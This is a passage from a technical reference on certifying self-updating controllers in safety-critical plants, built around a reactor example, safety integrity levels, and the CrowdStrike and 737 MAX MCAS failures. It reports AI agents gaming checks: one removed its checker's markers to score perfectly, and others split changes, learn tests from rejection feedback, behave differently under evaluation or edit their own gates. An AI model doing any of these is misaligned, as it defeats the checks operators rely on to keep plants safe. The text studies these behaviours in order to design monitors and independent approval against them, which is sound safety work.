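ASTM lists cheaper updates among the benefits. Developers can revise the complex function quickly, during certification and afterwards, with fewer changes to the approval. This is closer to a lighter tier based on architecture than any of the rules discussed earlier. But the ASTM document is an industry standard, and an aviation authority still has to accept it for a particular aircraft.

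A fixed safety layer reduces proof work by moving it from the complex function to the trusted components that guard it. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who helped to revise the standard, explain that these components must meet the assurance level that the complex function would otherwise have needed. If a failure could be catastrophic, the monitor, the switch and the recovery function all need the highest level. Engineers do this assurance work once, for components that are usually much smaller than the function they guard.

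### What the safety layer needs

The safety layer has to meet several conditions before the reactor's operator relaxes the checks on new control laws. If any one is not met, the proof behind the switching condition may not apply to the real plant.

#### Independence

A faulty update must not be able to disturb the safety layer. Car engineers call this freedom from interference, and consider interference through timing, memory and the exchange of information. Sha similarly requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part and that the simple part always runs on time.

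Timing matters because a control law stuck in a loop could use up the processor time the monitor needs. In the last section, two missed updates in a row let the temperature rise by as much as 18.4 degrees. Sha's group planned to put the simple controller on its own programmable chip, where faults in the operating system could not affect it.

Sensors are easier to overlook. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) explains that if designers place the monitor inside the boundary of the untrusted function, either the monitor is no more trustworthy than the function it watches, or the whole function has to meet the monitor's standard. The reactor's shared pressure filter creates the same problem, and a separate transmitter would again solve it.

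#### Enough actuator authority

The safety layer must be able to control the plant as well as monitor it. Suppose deposits reduce the coolant's effect from 0.5 to 0.3 degrees per point. A fully open valve then removes only 2.25 degrees a minute, while a bad feed can add 3. The layer can no longer guarantee recovery even from the reactor's setpoint, but the monitor, still using 0.5, would accept commands up to 7.5 degrees.

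Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how the plant behaves, so that the original Simplex design no longer works. They propose a version that handles both physical and software failures. Sharing a valve is another weakness, because if the coolant valve sticks, neither controller can use it. The reactor's trip, however, has its own valve on the feed.

#### Complete hazard coverage

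Nagarajan and colleagues require every point where the complex function may operate to have a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the system safe. If either is missing, engineers must add it or forbid the complex function from operating at that point.

The reactor shows why both are necessary. If a new control law runs the vessel too cold, the feed may build up without reacting. When it finally reacts, the pressure rises, the monitor detects it and the trip closes the feed valve, but this recovery comes too late because the vessel already holds enough material to burst it. The layer also needs a minimum temperature limit or a way to release the pressure.

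Some hazards have no simple monitor. For example, a monitor may be able to detect a side reaction that produces gas at a normal temperature only by estimating what is in the vessel. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* warns that such a monitor may itself be complex, perhaps even a learned model. Proving it safe could then be as hard as proving the controller safe.

#### A monitor that updates cannot alter

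The update machinery must not be able to change the monitor, its limits, the simple controller or the switch. *Certified Control* (2021) states that a monitor is a reliable foundation only if it is properly isolated and its check is sufficient for safety. In an experiment described earlier, a coding agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that its checker relied on. Hardware write protection is better than an instruction to leave the files alone. The proposal to make the trip wait for two high readings would change the layer itself, so the layer's protection is not a reason to check that proposal less strictly.

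### Monitoring the assumptions

All of this still depends on assumptions about the plant, some of which can be checked while it runs. In *A Safety-Case Approach For Certifying Adaptive Systems*, Rushby proposes deriving monitors from the safety case. Engineers write its claims as formal statements that the design has a certain property if certain assumptions hold. The proof fails in a proof tool until they have stated every assumption it needs. They can then build monitors for those assumptions.

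For the reactor, the monitor could compare each temperature with the equation's prediction without the feed, 1.1*x* − 0.5*u*. The difference should never exceed 3 degrees. With the deposits, opening the valve by 7.5 points cools the vessel 1.5 degrees less than predicted, so the difference passes 3 as soon as the feed adds more than 1.5 degrees. The monitor might not detect the deposits for some time, because the valve opening and the feed's heating have to occur in the same minute. When it does, the operator should stop relying on the switching condition.

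A monitor with a wrong assumption can itself be dangerous. Rushby gives the example of American Airlines Flight 903 in May 1997, when the pilots were trying to recover from a violent upset. The aircraft was rolling at more than 40 degrees a second. Its software treated that rate as implausible and triggered a reset, which left the pilots without their instruments during the recovery. A reactor monitor that treated a very fast pressure rise as a sensor fault would fail in the same way during a runaway reaction.

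Rushby also suggests that a monitor generated from a formally analysed safety case can be "possibly perfect", meaning that assessors can give a probability that it has no faults. Suppose they are 99% sure that it has none, and a control law issues a dangerous command in one hour out of 10,000. If the control law's dangerous commands are independent of whether the monitor is faulty, the chance that one gets past the monitor in a given hour is at most one in a million. An update could make the control law worse, but it wouldn't change the assessors' 99% confidence in the monitor. Independence is less certain for a controller that searches for better performance, because it might find the commands that a faulty monitor lets through.

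### When updates wear out the trip

A bad control law can still raise the demand rate on a trip that is completely separate from it. If the reactor's trip gets 0.5 demands a year and fails on 0.005 of them, the dangerous event happens 0.5 × 0.005 = 0.0025 times a year, or once in 400 years. Suppose a new control law saves coolant by running closer to the pressure limit, and this raises demands to 50 a year. The dangerous event then happens 50 × 0.005 = 0.25 times a year, or once in four years.

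The second figure is only a rough guide because the trip is no longer in low-demand mode, and the true figure depends on how the trip fails. If its software mishandles one pressure rise in 200, accidents increase in proportion to demands, and once in four years is about right.

Suppose instead that a valve can stick unnoticed and technicians test it once a year. A fault that appears at a random time stays hidden for six months on average, so a failure probability of 0.005 corresponds to about one fault every 100 years. One stuck valve can cause only one accident before somebody finds it, however many demands there are. The table compares the two cases.

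| Demands a year | Accident rate if each demand has a 0.005 chance of failure | Accident rate if all failures are hidden hardware faults |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Once in 400 years | Once in 470 years |
| 1 | Once in 200 years | Once in 270 years |
| 5 | Once in 40 years | Once in 125 years |
| 50 | Once in 4 years | Once in 102 years |

The plant is much less safe in either case, and the update also lowers the trip's rating from SIL 2 to SIL 1, even though it never touched the trip. One fault in 100 years is about 0.0000011 an hour, which is just outside the SIL 2 band and inside SIL 1 on the scale for high-demand functions.

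The Simplex layer has the same problem. If a poor control law makes the monitor step in every day, the layer operates in high-demand mode, where a claim needs far longer failure-free testing to support it. The operator therefore still needs a gate that limits how often a new law triggers the layer. This gate can rely on simulation, as in the earlier calculation of demands on the trip, because the safety layer prevents most of the gate's mistakes from becoming accidents.

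The operator cannot rely on the trip to reveal a bad control law. A law that causes 50 demands a year has only a 22% chance of causing one during 44 hours in service. Switches to the simple controller should give earlier warning, since they happen well before the pressure reaches the trip's limit. When the trip acts, the operator should restore a control law with a long record and install no more updates until someone finds the cause. At the normal demand rate, this would interrupt updates about once every two years.

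### The X-62A flights

The US Air Force and the research agency DARPA have tried frequent software changes behind a fixed safety layer on the same X-62A aircraft. In their Air Combat Evolution programme, learned controllers flew the jet in mock dogfights. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) gives the official count as more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software changes across 21 test flights. The flights took place between December 2022 and September 2023 (DefenseScoop, 2024).

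That averages nearly 5,000 changed lines per flight. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that engineers updated the control laws overnight and flew them the next morning. In December 2022, the X-62A also carried controllers from a separate Air Force programme. Engineers could switch between the two sets in minutes, according to Edwards AFB's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet*. An official from the second programme said the aircraft's safety trips were key to making changes this quickly.

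The safety trips did not change. They date from the late 1990s and monitor more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human pilot. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the limits also keep experiments within part of the F-16's full range, which leaves the pilot room to recover. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that every test flight was rated "low risk", meaning no riskier than flying an ordinary F-16.

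Safety pilots could also disconnect the AI themselves. Kohler reports that they never had to during the dogfights, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. This result covers only the pilots' interventions in one part of the programme. Kohler gives no count of automatic trips, which would better measure how much the new software relied on the layer.

Twenty-one flights are also too few to show much on their own. Even if none ended in an accident, they would rule out only an accident rate above about one flight in five, at 99% confidence. The case for safety rested mainly on the trips' long record and on the pilots. People prepared and released every change, so the programme is evidence about the pace of change but not about software that approves its own updates.

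The reactor's operator could copy the fixed limits and the reduced operating range, but a plant that runs continuously for years has no equivalent of a test pilot ready to use the switch. The simple controller and the trip would have to make the plant safe by themselves.

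## How can safety integrity levels be mapped onto categories of change?

A SIL belongs to a safety function, so an operator cannot look up the SIL of a change. Omron's *What Is Meant By A SILn System, Subsystem Or Component?* explains that even the label "SIL 2 transmitter" means only that the transmitter can support safety functions up to SIL 2.

Engineers therefore have to start with the change, identify every safety function it can affect, and use the SILs of those functions to determine the required evidence. An edit that can affect both a SIL 1 alarm and the reactor's SIL 2 trip needs the evidence for SIL 2. Even a long rewrite needs no SIL evidence if it cannot affect any safety function, though it may need other checks.

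Shared parts need particular care because, according to Omron, a subsystem's capability limits the SIL of every function that uses it. If the reactor's pressure filter is ordinary control code, developed to no particular SIL, the trip that gets its pressure reading through it cannot properly be rated SIL 2, even before anyone changes the filter.

### What published schemes offer

No published standard appears to set out what evidence each kind of change needs at each SIL, but several schemes supply parts of such a mapping.

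TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reproduces, has a table that combines usage levels with technology classes. The table allows even Class III technology if it is fully segregated from the safety function. But the table grades how people use AI, and includes neither SILs nor kinds of change. EASA's aviation rule combines the software level with the kind of edit, but it determines who approves a change rather than what evidence the change needs.

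EU railway law uses more criteria. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), a company that wants to make a change affecting safety must decide whether the change is "significant". It considers six things:

- the worst credible consequence of a failure, given the other safety barriers
- how new the change is, to the industry and to the company
- how complex it is
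- whether the company will be unable to monitor it and intervene
- whether the company will be unable to go back to the old system
- "additionality", the combined effect with recent changes that the company judged not significant.

A significant change needs a full risk assessment and an independent assessor. For any other change, the company only has to document its reasons. Two outcomes are too few for a controller that proposes 200 changes a year, and the decision depends on expert judgement, which software cannot provide. But the last three criteria apply directly to automatic updates.

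For robots and other machines with learned controllers, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes an impact analysis for every safety-relevant change. A minor change may need only regression tests aimed at what it affects. A change to the machine's body, physical authority, exposure to hazards or core behaviour may need a new evaluation of the whole system. The framework also grades how well evidence supports a claim of trustworthiness, from T0 to T5, but these grades are not binding and do not correspond to SILs. Its survey of existing standards found none that covers learned intelligence, physical interaction, evaluation and later changes together.

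Gong and colleagues recommend scaling safeguards with an update's scope, its persistence and how far its effects can spread, with the strongest checks on shared components, evaluators and update procedures. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) suggests that a component update may need only local re-assurance if it keeps its interface contract, but may invalidate several safety claims if it moves the boundary between components. The paper adds that researchers have yet to develop principled rules for making this distinction.

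The most explicit scheme is for software agents that revise their own prompts and tools. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (Wang and Qi, 2026) describes a company platform that installs a change without human involvement only if it has kept the old version and someone has measured how well the automatic judge agrees with a trusted reference. Otherwise, the platform rejects the change and records why.

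The second condition came from experience with one of the platform's AI judges, which was supposed to mark down unbalanced training data. In 9 of 37 configurations, it gave the same score at all four levels of imbalance without reporting an error. Wang and Qi recommend removing the property that a gate is supposed to measure and confirming that the score changes. Their experiments covered prompt edits in software agents, and their finding that weaker judges chose worse changes was not statistically significant, but this check takes very little effort. At the reactor, engineers could submit a control law that never opens the coolant valve and confirm that the gate rejects it.

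### A decision procedure

The following procedure and table are this reference's own synthesis, and no standards body has adopted them. They lead to one of four outcomes:

- Check: software confirms that the change lies within a proved or authorised envelope, then installs it.
- Test: the change must pass an empirical safety gate, and the old version stays ready for rollback.
- Prove: the change needs a machine-checked proof of a fixed safety property, as well as tests.
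- Reassess: people repeat the relevant part of the safety assessment, and the software may not install the change itself.

For each proposal, the operator works through six questions.

1. Does the change touch the update machinery? This includes the gate, its tests, the limits of any envelope, the rollback mechanism and the rules for answering these questions. If so, the outcome is Reassess.
2. Can the change affect a safety function, directly or through something shared? The analysis must follow signals, processor time, memory, networks, power supplies and valves. If nobody can tell, the answer is yes.
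3. What is the highest SIL among the affected functions? The operator should use the level each function will need after the change, because the change may make a failure more harmful.
4. Does the change stay inside an envelope that somebody has already proved or authorised, and do the envelope's assumptions still hold? The answer, together with the kind of change and the SIL, gives an outcome in the table.
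5. Can the change raise demands on the trip or the runtime safety layer? If so, it must also pass a test showing that demands stay below a fixed limit, unless the envelope's analysis already covers them.
6. Can the plant detect a fault and reverse its effects before harm occurs? If not, a change in the table's first column moves up one outcome, from Check to Test or from Test to Prove.

The last question applies only to the first column. A fault in a low-demand safety function usually stays hidden until the function is needed, so the SIL columns are already based on the assumption that nobody will notice it in time.

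| Kind of change | No safety function affected | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter inside a proved or authorised envelope | Check | Check | Check | Prove | Reassess |
| New code, or a parameter outside its envelope, with safety requirements unchanged | Test | Test | Prove | Reassess | Reassess |
| Retrained policy | Test | Reassess | Reassess | Reassess | Reassess |
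| Change to what a safety function does, including its limits and response time | Not applicable | Reassess | Reassess | Reassess | Reassess |
| Update machinery | Reassess | Reassess | Reassess | Reassess | Reassess |

The SIL columns apply to functions in low-demand mode. For a function in high-demand or continuous mode, a single plant cannot collect enough failure-free hours between updates, so each "Test" entry changes to "Prove".

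The table shows what the evidence could support, but current standards allow less. Under the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, named people must approve each modification to safety software. An operator who follows that edition can use the SIL columns to decide what evidence to give those people, but still needs their approval to install a change.

### Why the boundaries fall where they do

A parameter inside its envelope gets the lightest treatment because people have already examined every value it can take. US medical-device law and the EU's Machinery Regulation can both accommodate automatic changes within limits that people reviewed in advance. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) offers a formal counterpart, in which self-modification does not move the verification problem into a harder class if the rule for admitting changes and the bounds on candidate programs stay fixed.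 The paper warns that this does not provide a sound admission test for arbitrary self-modifying software.

At SIL 3, tests alone are too weak to support an envelope, because a small error in the test rig can use up the whole allowance for failures. Each new value should come with a proof, which may be a line of arithmetic. The step to Reassess at SIL 4 is more a matter of judgement. Under EASA's guidance, a parameter change within a verified range is not automatically major, even for the most critical software, but an approved organisation still signs it off. Few plants would save much by retuning a SIL 4 function without a person involved.

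New code that affects no safety function can be approved on tests, without formal proof, because the trip and the safety layer limit the damage if the gate approves a bad change. The tests must still be good. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a successful adaptation is not evidence that the system is still safe, and recommends frozen regression scenarios, gradual release and keeping a saved version to restore. If monitoring shows a problem, the operator should freeze learning, restore the saved version, narrow the operating range or call for human review.

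For code in a safety function, the table's requirement changes from Test to Prove at SIL 2. A test gate can support a claim for one update at that level, so an engineer who edits the trip once in five years may not need a proof. But the gate's errors add up over a stream of automatic updates. Several of IEC 61508's recommendations, including those on re-verification, formal proof and dynamic reconfiguration, also become stricter at SIL 2.

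At SIL 3, the mapping moves from Prove to Reassess because the assumptions behind a proof may be wrong. Suppose a proof about trip code assumes that pressure never rises faster than 0.5 bar a second, and there is a 1% chance that this is wrong in a way that stops the trip from working. This doubt alone could give the function a failure probability of 0.01, which is the weak end of SIL 2. A SIL 3 claim would need the doubt to be below 0.1%. Human reassessment cannot guarantee that either, but it is the only one of the four outcomes in which somebody re-examines the assumptions.

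Retrained policies go to Reassess in every SIL column, because TR 5469's example scheme does not allow learning in service inside a safety-related system and a trained network has no explicit specification to prove it against. Changes to a safety function's requirements also go to Reassess, because a proof can show only that software meets a requirement, and somebody has to decide whether the new requirement is right. Changes to the update machinery could weaken the checks on every later change, whatever the SIL of the plant's functions.

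### The reactor's five changes

In this example, the reactor has the runtime safety layer described earlier, the trip runs on its own safety controller, and the pressure filter is still shared.

| Proposal | Deciding fact | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from 1.2 to 1.3 | Inside the analysed range | Check |
| Rewritten control law | Affects no safety function, but may raise demands on the trip | Test |
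| Longer time constant for the pressure filter | Delays the SIL 2 trip through a shared signal | Reassess |
| Trip waits for two high readings | Changes what the SIL 2 trip does | Reassess |
| Slow simulation dropped from the gate | Changes the update machinery | Reassess |

The gain needs only an automatic check, but the check should cover the plant's behaviour as well as the gain's value. Under the barrier condition used earlier, the next temperature deviation stays within 10 degrees if the gain multiplied by the coolant's effect is between 0.4 and 1.8 and the valve has room to open. At commissioning, each percentage point of valve opening lowered the temperature by 0.5 degrees, so any gain of at least 0.8 met the lower limit. If deposits reduce this effect to 0.4 degrees, the gain must be at least 1.0, and part of the range that engineers declared acceptable is no longer safe. The new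 gain of 1.3 would still pass because the product would be 0.52. An operator who defines the envelope as a limit on the product and regularly measures the coolant's effect doesn't have to guess when the original analysis will go out of date.

The rewritten control law replaces far more code than the filter change, yet it is in a lower tier because the safety layer checks every command and the trip can still act. The gate must show that the new law will not cause too many demands, and the old law must be ready to take over. Without the safety layer, a bad command could overheat the vessel before anyone restored the old law. The sixth question would then move the rewrite up to Prove, and the controller would have to prove that the new law meets the valve contract.

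The filter ranks above the control law because an error in the filter weakens the trip, which is the last safety layer, while an error in the control law leaves the trip intact. The filter change alters only one number, but it makes the trip act 9 seconds later. Nothing unusual would happen in daily operation, so the plant might run for a year before a real pressure rise revealed the mistake.

There are two ways to move the filter into a lower tier. The better one is to give the trip its own transmitter and signal path. Changing the filter would then affect no safety function, so the change could go through the same tests as a change to a control law. The other is to authorise a range of time constants in advance. If engineers allowed values up to 3 seconds, the longest permitted delay would add 0.4 bar to the pressure at which the trip acts when pressure climbs at 0.2 bar a second. They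 could subtract that from the vessel's margin once, and later changes within the range would need only a check. They would still need to show that the filter's code is good enough to support a SIL 2 function.

The two-reading rule would add only a small delay, and people may well approve it, but the controller cannot install it just because it would reduce false alarms.

Four months without a rejection is weak evidence that the slow simulation can be dropped. At ten unsafe proposals a year, only about three reach the gate in that time. If the simulation is the only test that would catch one unsafe proposal in ten, it has about a 72% chance of rejecting nothing over those four months, so the operator should expect a record without rejections even if the test is useful. For changes to an evaluator, *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* proposes running the old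 and new versions on the same set of frozen candidates and comparing both with a protected reference. Engineers could do this with the controller's past proposals and some control laws known to be unsafe, to find out which decisions change.

### The CrowdStrike update

Two well-known failures show how people can put a change in the wrong category. In neither case did software write its own changes.

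On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released an update that put more than 8 million Windows computers into reboot loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. The company's Falcon sensor runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system. CrowdStrike updates the sensor's program through one process and the patterns the sensor searches for through a faster one. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes the patterns as "configuration data" and "not code or a kernel driver".

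In February, a new release of the sensor defined a type of pattern with 21 input fields, but the program supplied only 20 values. Every test, and the first few sets of patterns in service, used a wildcard in the last field, which matches any value, so the program never had to read that field. In July, a new set required a specific value in field 21, and the computer crashed when the program tried to read a value that did not exist.

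CrowdStrike had a gate, the Content Validator, but its design assumed that the program would supply 21 values. In its first account, quoted in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, the company said it released the patterns because of earlier tests, trust in the validator and previous successful deployments. None of that evidence covered the relevant field.

Under the procedure, calling the patterns "data" would not have been enough to decide the category of the change. Answering the second question means tracing their effects to the kernel component that reads them, and from there to everything else on the computer. Falcon is not a safety function as IEC 61508 defines the term, but a plant that ran its trip on a computer with Falcon installed would have to treat every new set of patterns as able to affect the trip.

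The fourth question is less reliable. An operator who trusted the validator would have answered that the update was inside its envelope. To avoid this mistake, the envelope must include only combinations that somebody has proved or tested, so that the first use of a field counts as outside it. The sixth question gives a clearer answer, because a computer that crashes whenever it starts cannot be relied on to download a fix. That should have ruled out installing the update everywhere at once. CrowdStrike has since added staged releases, a check on the number of fields, and tests that put specific values in every field.

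### MCAS and the 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on Boeing's 737 MAX pushed the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser. Boeing first designed it for rare high-speed manoeuvres and let it move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees. During development, Boeing extended it to low speeds, where the stabiliser has less effect, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees for each activation. The low-speed version no longer needed a high g-force reading before it acted, so a faulty signal from a single angle-of-attack sensor could trigger it. This happened on at least three flights in October 2018 and March 2019. One crew landed safely, but the other two flights crashed, killing 346 people.

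The change to MCAS consisted of a larger number and a wider range of conditions in the code, but it let the software move a control surface about four times as far in each activation. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists a change in physical authority among those that may need a new evaluation of the whole system. The MCAS case supports that rule, because the new limit was so far outside the old one that no earlier analysis could cover it.

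Boeing's more important mistake was underestimating the level of safety that the function needed. It rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below "catastrophic", and kept that rating after it enlarged the function. A major failure condition requires less protection than a catastrophic one, and Boeing accepted dependence on one sensor. This is why the third question is about the SIL that each function will need *after* the change. If an update lets the reactor's controller command a larger feed valve, the SIL calculation based on the smaller valve no longer applies, even if the trip's code is identical.

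Boeing also relied on pilots to recognise and counter a false activation within seconds. On the accident flights, the crews faced several warnings at once, and MCAS activated again after they corrected it. The answer to the sixth question should therefore be realistic about people as well as software. An operator who plans for a person to reverse a bad update should measure how long that takes during a busy shift with other alarms sounding.

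The procedure would have sent the MCAS change for human review, which it received anyway. A Reassess classification prevents automatic installation and requires someone to reopen the analysis, but it cannot ensure that they question the right assumption.

### Size, splitting and drift

Some certification schemes use the size of a change to trigger recertification. *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (2025) lists a change of more than 30% in data distribution or model architecture as one reason to recertify an airborne image-recognition system. Size is easy to measure, and a rough trigger may be good enough for a low-criticality system. It is a poor trigger for controllers, because a one-character edit can reverse a command and a rewrite of thousands of lines may only rename variables.

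None of the six questions depends on the size of the change. A large or complicated change makes the second question harder to answer, so an operator might reasonably send every very large rewrite for human review. But being small should never be a reason to give an edit a lighter tier.

A tier with a threshold also allows a large change to pass as a series of small ones. If the operator authorises any filter change that delays the trip by no more than 1 second, the controller could raise the time constant from 1 second to 10 in nine steps, each of which would pass. At one proposal every 44 hours, this would take less than 17 days. It requires no intent to evade the rule, because a search that proposes small improvements and keeps whatever passes will produce such a sequence.

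The remedy is to compare each proposal with the last version that people assessed, not with the version it replaces. The second step would then count as a delay of 2 seconds and fail. The envelope should also state absolute limits, such as a time constant of at most 3 seconds, rather than a permitted amount of change. For the same purpose, the railway rule on additionality requires a company to add up its recent minor changes before it calls the next one minor.

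A change can also be split by kind. For example, one proposal adds a control mode that nothing uses yet, and tests find no effect on the plant. A later proposal switches the mode on by changing a setting from 0 to 1. The first looks harmless, and the second looks like a parameter change within its range. The CrowdStrike fault arose in a similar way, though nobody intended it. The February release contained the faulty field, and the July patterns made the program read it. The gate should therefore test dormant code as though it were active. If a setting turns on code that no test has exercised, the operator should classify the setting as new code.

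Drift is harder to prevent, because each change can be honest, complete and acceptable by itself. Gong and colleagues give the example of a power-grid controller that gets better at handling typical loads while slowly losing its margin for rare emergencies. Suppose the reactor's gate accepts any control law that causes at most 5% more demands on the trip than the previous one. If every update adds the full 5%, demands grow from 0.5 a year to 5.7 after 50 updates, since 1.05^50 is about 11.5. At 171 installations a year, this takes about three and a half months. If the trip fails on 0.005 of demands, the dangerous event then happens about once in 35 years instead of once in 400.

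A fixed limit of one demand a year, applied to every law, prevents this kind of drift, as does any property that each new version must meet in full, such as the valve contract. The remaining risk comes from combinations of changes that no limit covers. For example, one update might run the vessel slightly warmer, another might slow the feed, and a third might rely on an alarm that rarely sounded under the old conditions. Gong and colleagues list the safety of combined updates as an open problem, and it is not yet clear which safety properties survive a long series of mixed changes.

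Until that is settled, the operator can limit the total change from the assessed version. The limits might cover the pressure margin used, the shift in normal operating temperature and the number of code changes installed. When any limit is reached, the next proposal goes to Reassess even if it would otherwise need only a check, and reviewers examine the controller with all its accumulated changes rather than just the latest edit. If they accept it, that version becomes the new baseline. The limits should still refer to the vessel's original safety margins, or a series of generous baselines could drift as well.

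## Who decides the category and keeps the evidence valid when the system writes its own changes?

At one proposal every 44 hours, the operator will want a program, the change classifier, to answer most of the six questions used to sort changes. The answers decide which checks a change goes through, so a wrong answer can make all the later checks irrelevant.

Suppose the classifier misses that the controller and the trip share a pressure signal. It labels the filter's longer time constant "no safety function affected" and sends the change to the test gate. The gate simulates the reactor, finds the temperature as steady as before and accepts the change. The gate has worked as designed, but its tests were written for control laws and none measures how long the trip takes, so even ten times as many simulations would not reveal the 9-second delay. The people who might have noticed it never see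 the proposal.

### How reliable the classifier must be

We can estimate how often the classifier may make this mistake. Suppose the controller proposes one change a year that would stop the trip from working, and the classifier sends a share *m* of such changes to a tier whose checks cannot detect the effect. The fault then stays in place until the trip's annual test, on average six months later. This adds 0.5*m* to the trip's own failure probability of 0.005.

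| Share of dangerous changes misclassified | Added failure probability | Total | Level achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.055 | SIL 1 |
| 1% | 0.005 | 0.01 | Border of SIL 1 and SIL 2 |
| 0.2% | 0.001 | 0.006 | SIL 2 |

If the operator lets misclassification use up a tenth of the SIL 2 allowance, the classifier may miss only one dangerous change in 500, a failure probability of 0.002, which is itself in the SIL 2 band. With ten dangerous proposals a year, the limit would be one in 5,000, which would be SIL 3 for a low-demand function. The classifier therefore needs at least the integrity of the most demanding safety function that a misclassified change could compromise. A function separated from the controller does not depend on the classifier, which is another reason to give the trip its own transmitter.

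This rule is an inference from IEC 61508 clauses written for human teams. A draft of Part 1 (IEC, 1997) required functional safety assessment of tools used in design or assessment, to a degree that depended on their effect on safety. It also based the required independence of software assessors on the safety function with the highest SIL.

A short, fixed program is a more realistic choice for assigning the category than a language model that reads each proposal and estimates its risk, because the language model would be very hard to qualify at SIL 2. The program could send every change to Reassess unless it can confirm a few facts, such as that the change alters only the control-law file and that nothing in that file feeds the trip. When it cannot confirm these facts, the engineers lose some time but the plant is not endangered. A language model could still help if the operator allows it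 to move a change into a stricter tier but never into a lighter one.

### Degrees of independence

When a change goes to people, IEC 61508 grades how separate the assessors must be from those who did the work. These are the minimum levels for software and hardware development, using the same HR ("highly recommended") and NR ("not recommended") labels as the technique tables:

| Assessor | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
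|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent person | HR | HR1 | NR | NR |
| Independent department | – | HR2 | HR1 | NR |
| Independent organisation | – | – | HR2 | HR |

Where a column has both HR1 and HR2, only one applies. HR2 is more appropriate when the team has little experience with similar designs, or when the design or technology is complex or new. HR1 then counts as "not recommended". Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* gives equivalent minimum levels for the 2010 edition.

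For an ordinary SIL 2 trip, an independent person may be enough. If an AI system proposes edits to the trip's software, the trip is new enough to call for an independent department. A second table in the 1997 draft covers the phases that include operation and modification, and it bases the required independence on consequence instead of SIL. Under that table, a single independent person is also not enough if a burst vessel could kill several people.

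The labels depend on how a company is organised. Omron cites a note in the standard under which an internal group can count as an independent organisation if its management and resources are separate from those of the developers. A small firm may have to hire outsiders even to get an independent person. *The art of assessing functional safety through the supply chain*, an undated article by Nunns of the automation company ABB, describes the process industry's standard, IEC 61511, as less strict because it does not tie independence to SIL or consequence. Nunns therefore advises companies to decide at the outset which standard they will follow. The article may predate the 2016 edition of IEC 61511, so a plant operator should check the current text.

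### When one AI system writes everything

Independence between people removes pressure to approve a colleague's work and brings in someone with different assumptions. If one AI system writes the change, the tests and the impact analysis, the second benefit disappears.

Suppose each of these three items has a one-in-ten chance of omitting the shared pressure signal. If the omissions are independent, all three omit it in one change out of 1,000. If one AI system produces all three from the same mistaken picture of the plant, all three omit it in one change out of ten. The results will also look reassuring, because the impact analysis predicts no effect on the trip and the tests find none.

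Using a second copy of the system with different instructions to evaluate changes does not ensure that the evidence is valid. Gong and colleagues warn that evaluators with shared training data may have correlated biases, and that a system may behave differently when it anticipates an evaluation. They recommend tests the system has never seen, isolated execution and restricted access to the evaluator. They list how much independence a reliable safety claim needs as an open problem.

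For the reactor, it is best to draw each item from a different source. A separate tool can extract the impact analysis from the installed program rather than from the controller's description of the change. Engineers can write the tests before they see any proposal. The controller may then write its own control law, and even a proof of it, because a proof checker's result does not depend on the author's honesty or understanding.

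The gate should also limit the feedback it gives the controller. Nunns includes a code of conduct for assessors, under which they should give advice only if it cannot compromise their independence. A gate that explains every rejection in detail gives the controller advice that can compromise the gate's independence, and after 100 rejections the controller may have learned more about the tests than about the plant. The operator could explain results fully for one set of tests, report only a pass or fail for another, and replace the second set from time to time.

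Human assessors also lose a source of evidence, because there is no one they can question about why the controller chose a particular formula. The 1997 draft gives assessors access to everyone involved in the work, and Lundteigen, in *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, describes questioning those people as a normal part of an assessment. Assessors can ask the AI system, but its answer also comes from the system they are assessing.

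Nunns distinguishes an audit, which checks whether people followed the procedures, from an assessment, which judges whether the provisions are adequate for safety. A program can audit all 200 changes a year, but the independent assessors still have to judge whether the procedures are adequate.

### An authority the software cannot change

Researchers have seen self-improving agents satisfy a check without doing what the check was meant to measure. If such an agent can also edit the check, one bad edit affects every later decision. The reactor's gate initially accepts 2% of unsafe proposals, or 0.2 unsafe installations a year. If the controller removes a test and the rate rises to 20%, the expected number rises to two a year until someone restores the test. The weakened gate is also less likely to block the next change to the tests.

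Gong and colleagues argue that the power to approve lasting updates should be separate from the power to propose them. For changes to evaluators or update procedures, they want approval to stay with an authority that the proposed update cannot modify or replace. For example, a coding agent may propose new skills but may not alter security tests or extend its own permissions. They add that passing a gate gives evidence for a decision but does not authorise anything, so an automatic installation still relies on the people who approved the tier's rules.

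The operator can build this separation into the equipment. The controller could have permission to write only to one folder, where it would put its proposals. A second computer would run the classifier and the gate, then sign accepted changes with a digital key, and the plant would install only signed changes. Changing anything on the second computer would require another key, which two engineers hold. The classifier's rules, the error budget and the list of protected files belong on that computer, because editing any of them could have the same effect as removing a test.

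A fixed gate can go out of date because new control laws may fail in ways that the old tests do not cover. Gong and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They propose comparing the old and new versions of the gate side by side, as in the earlier proposal for changes to an evaluator, so engineers can improve the gate as often as they like. The controller may suggest new tests, provided that people decide whether to adopt them.

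### Tracing evidence to what it depends on

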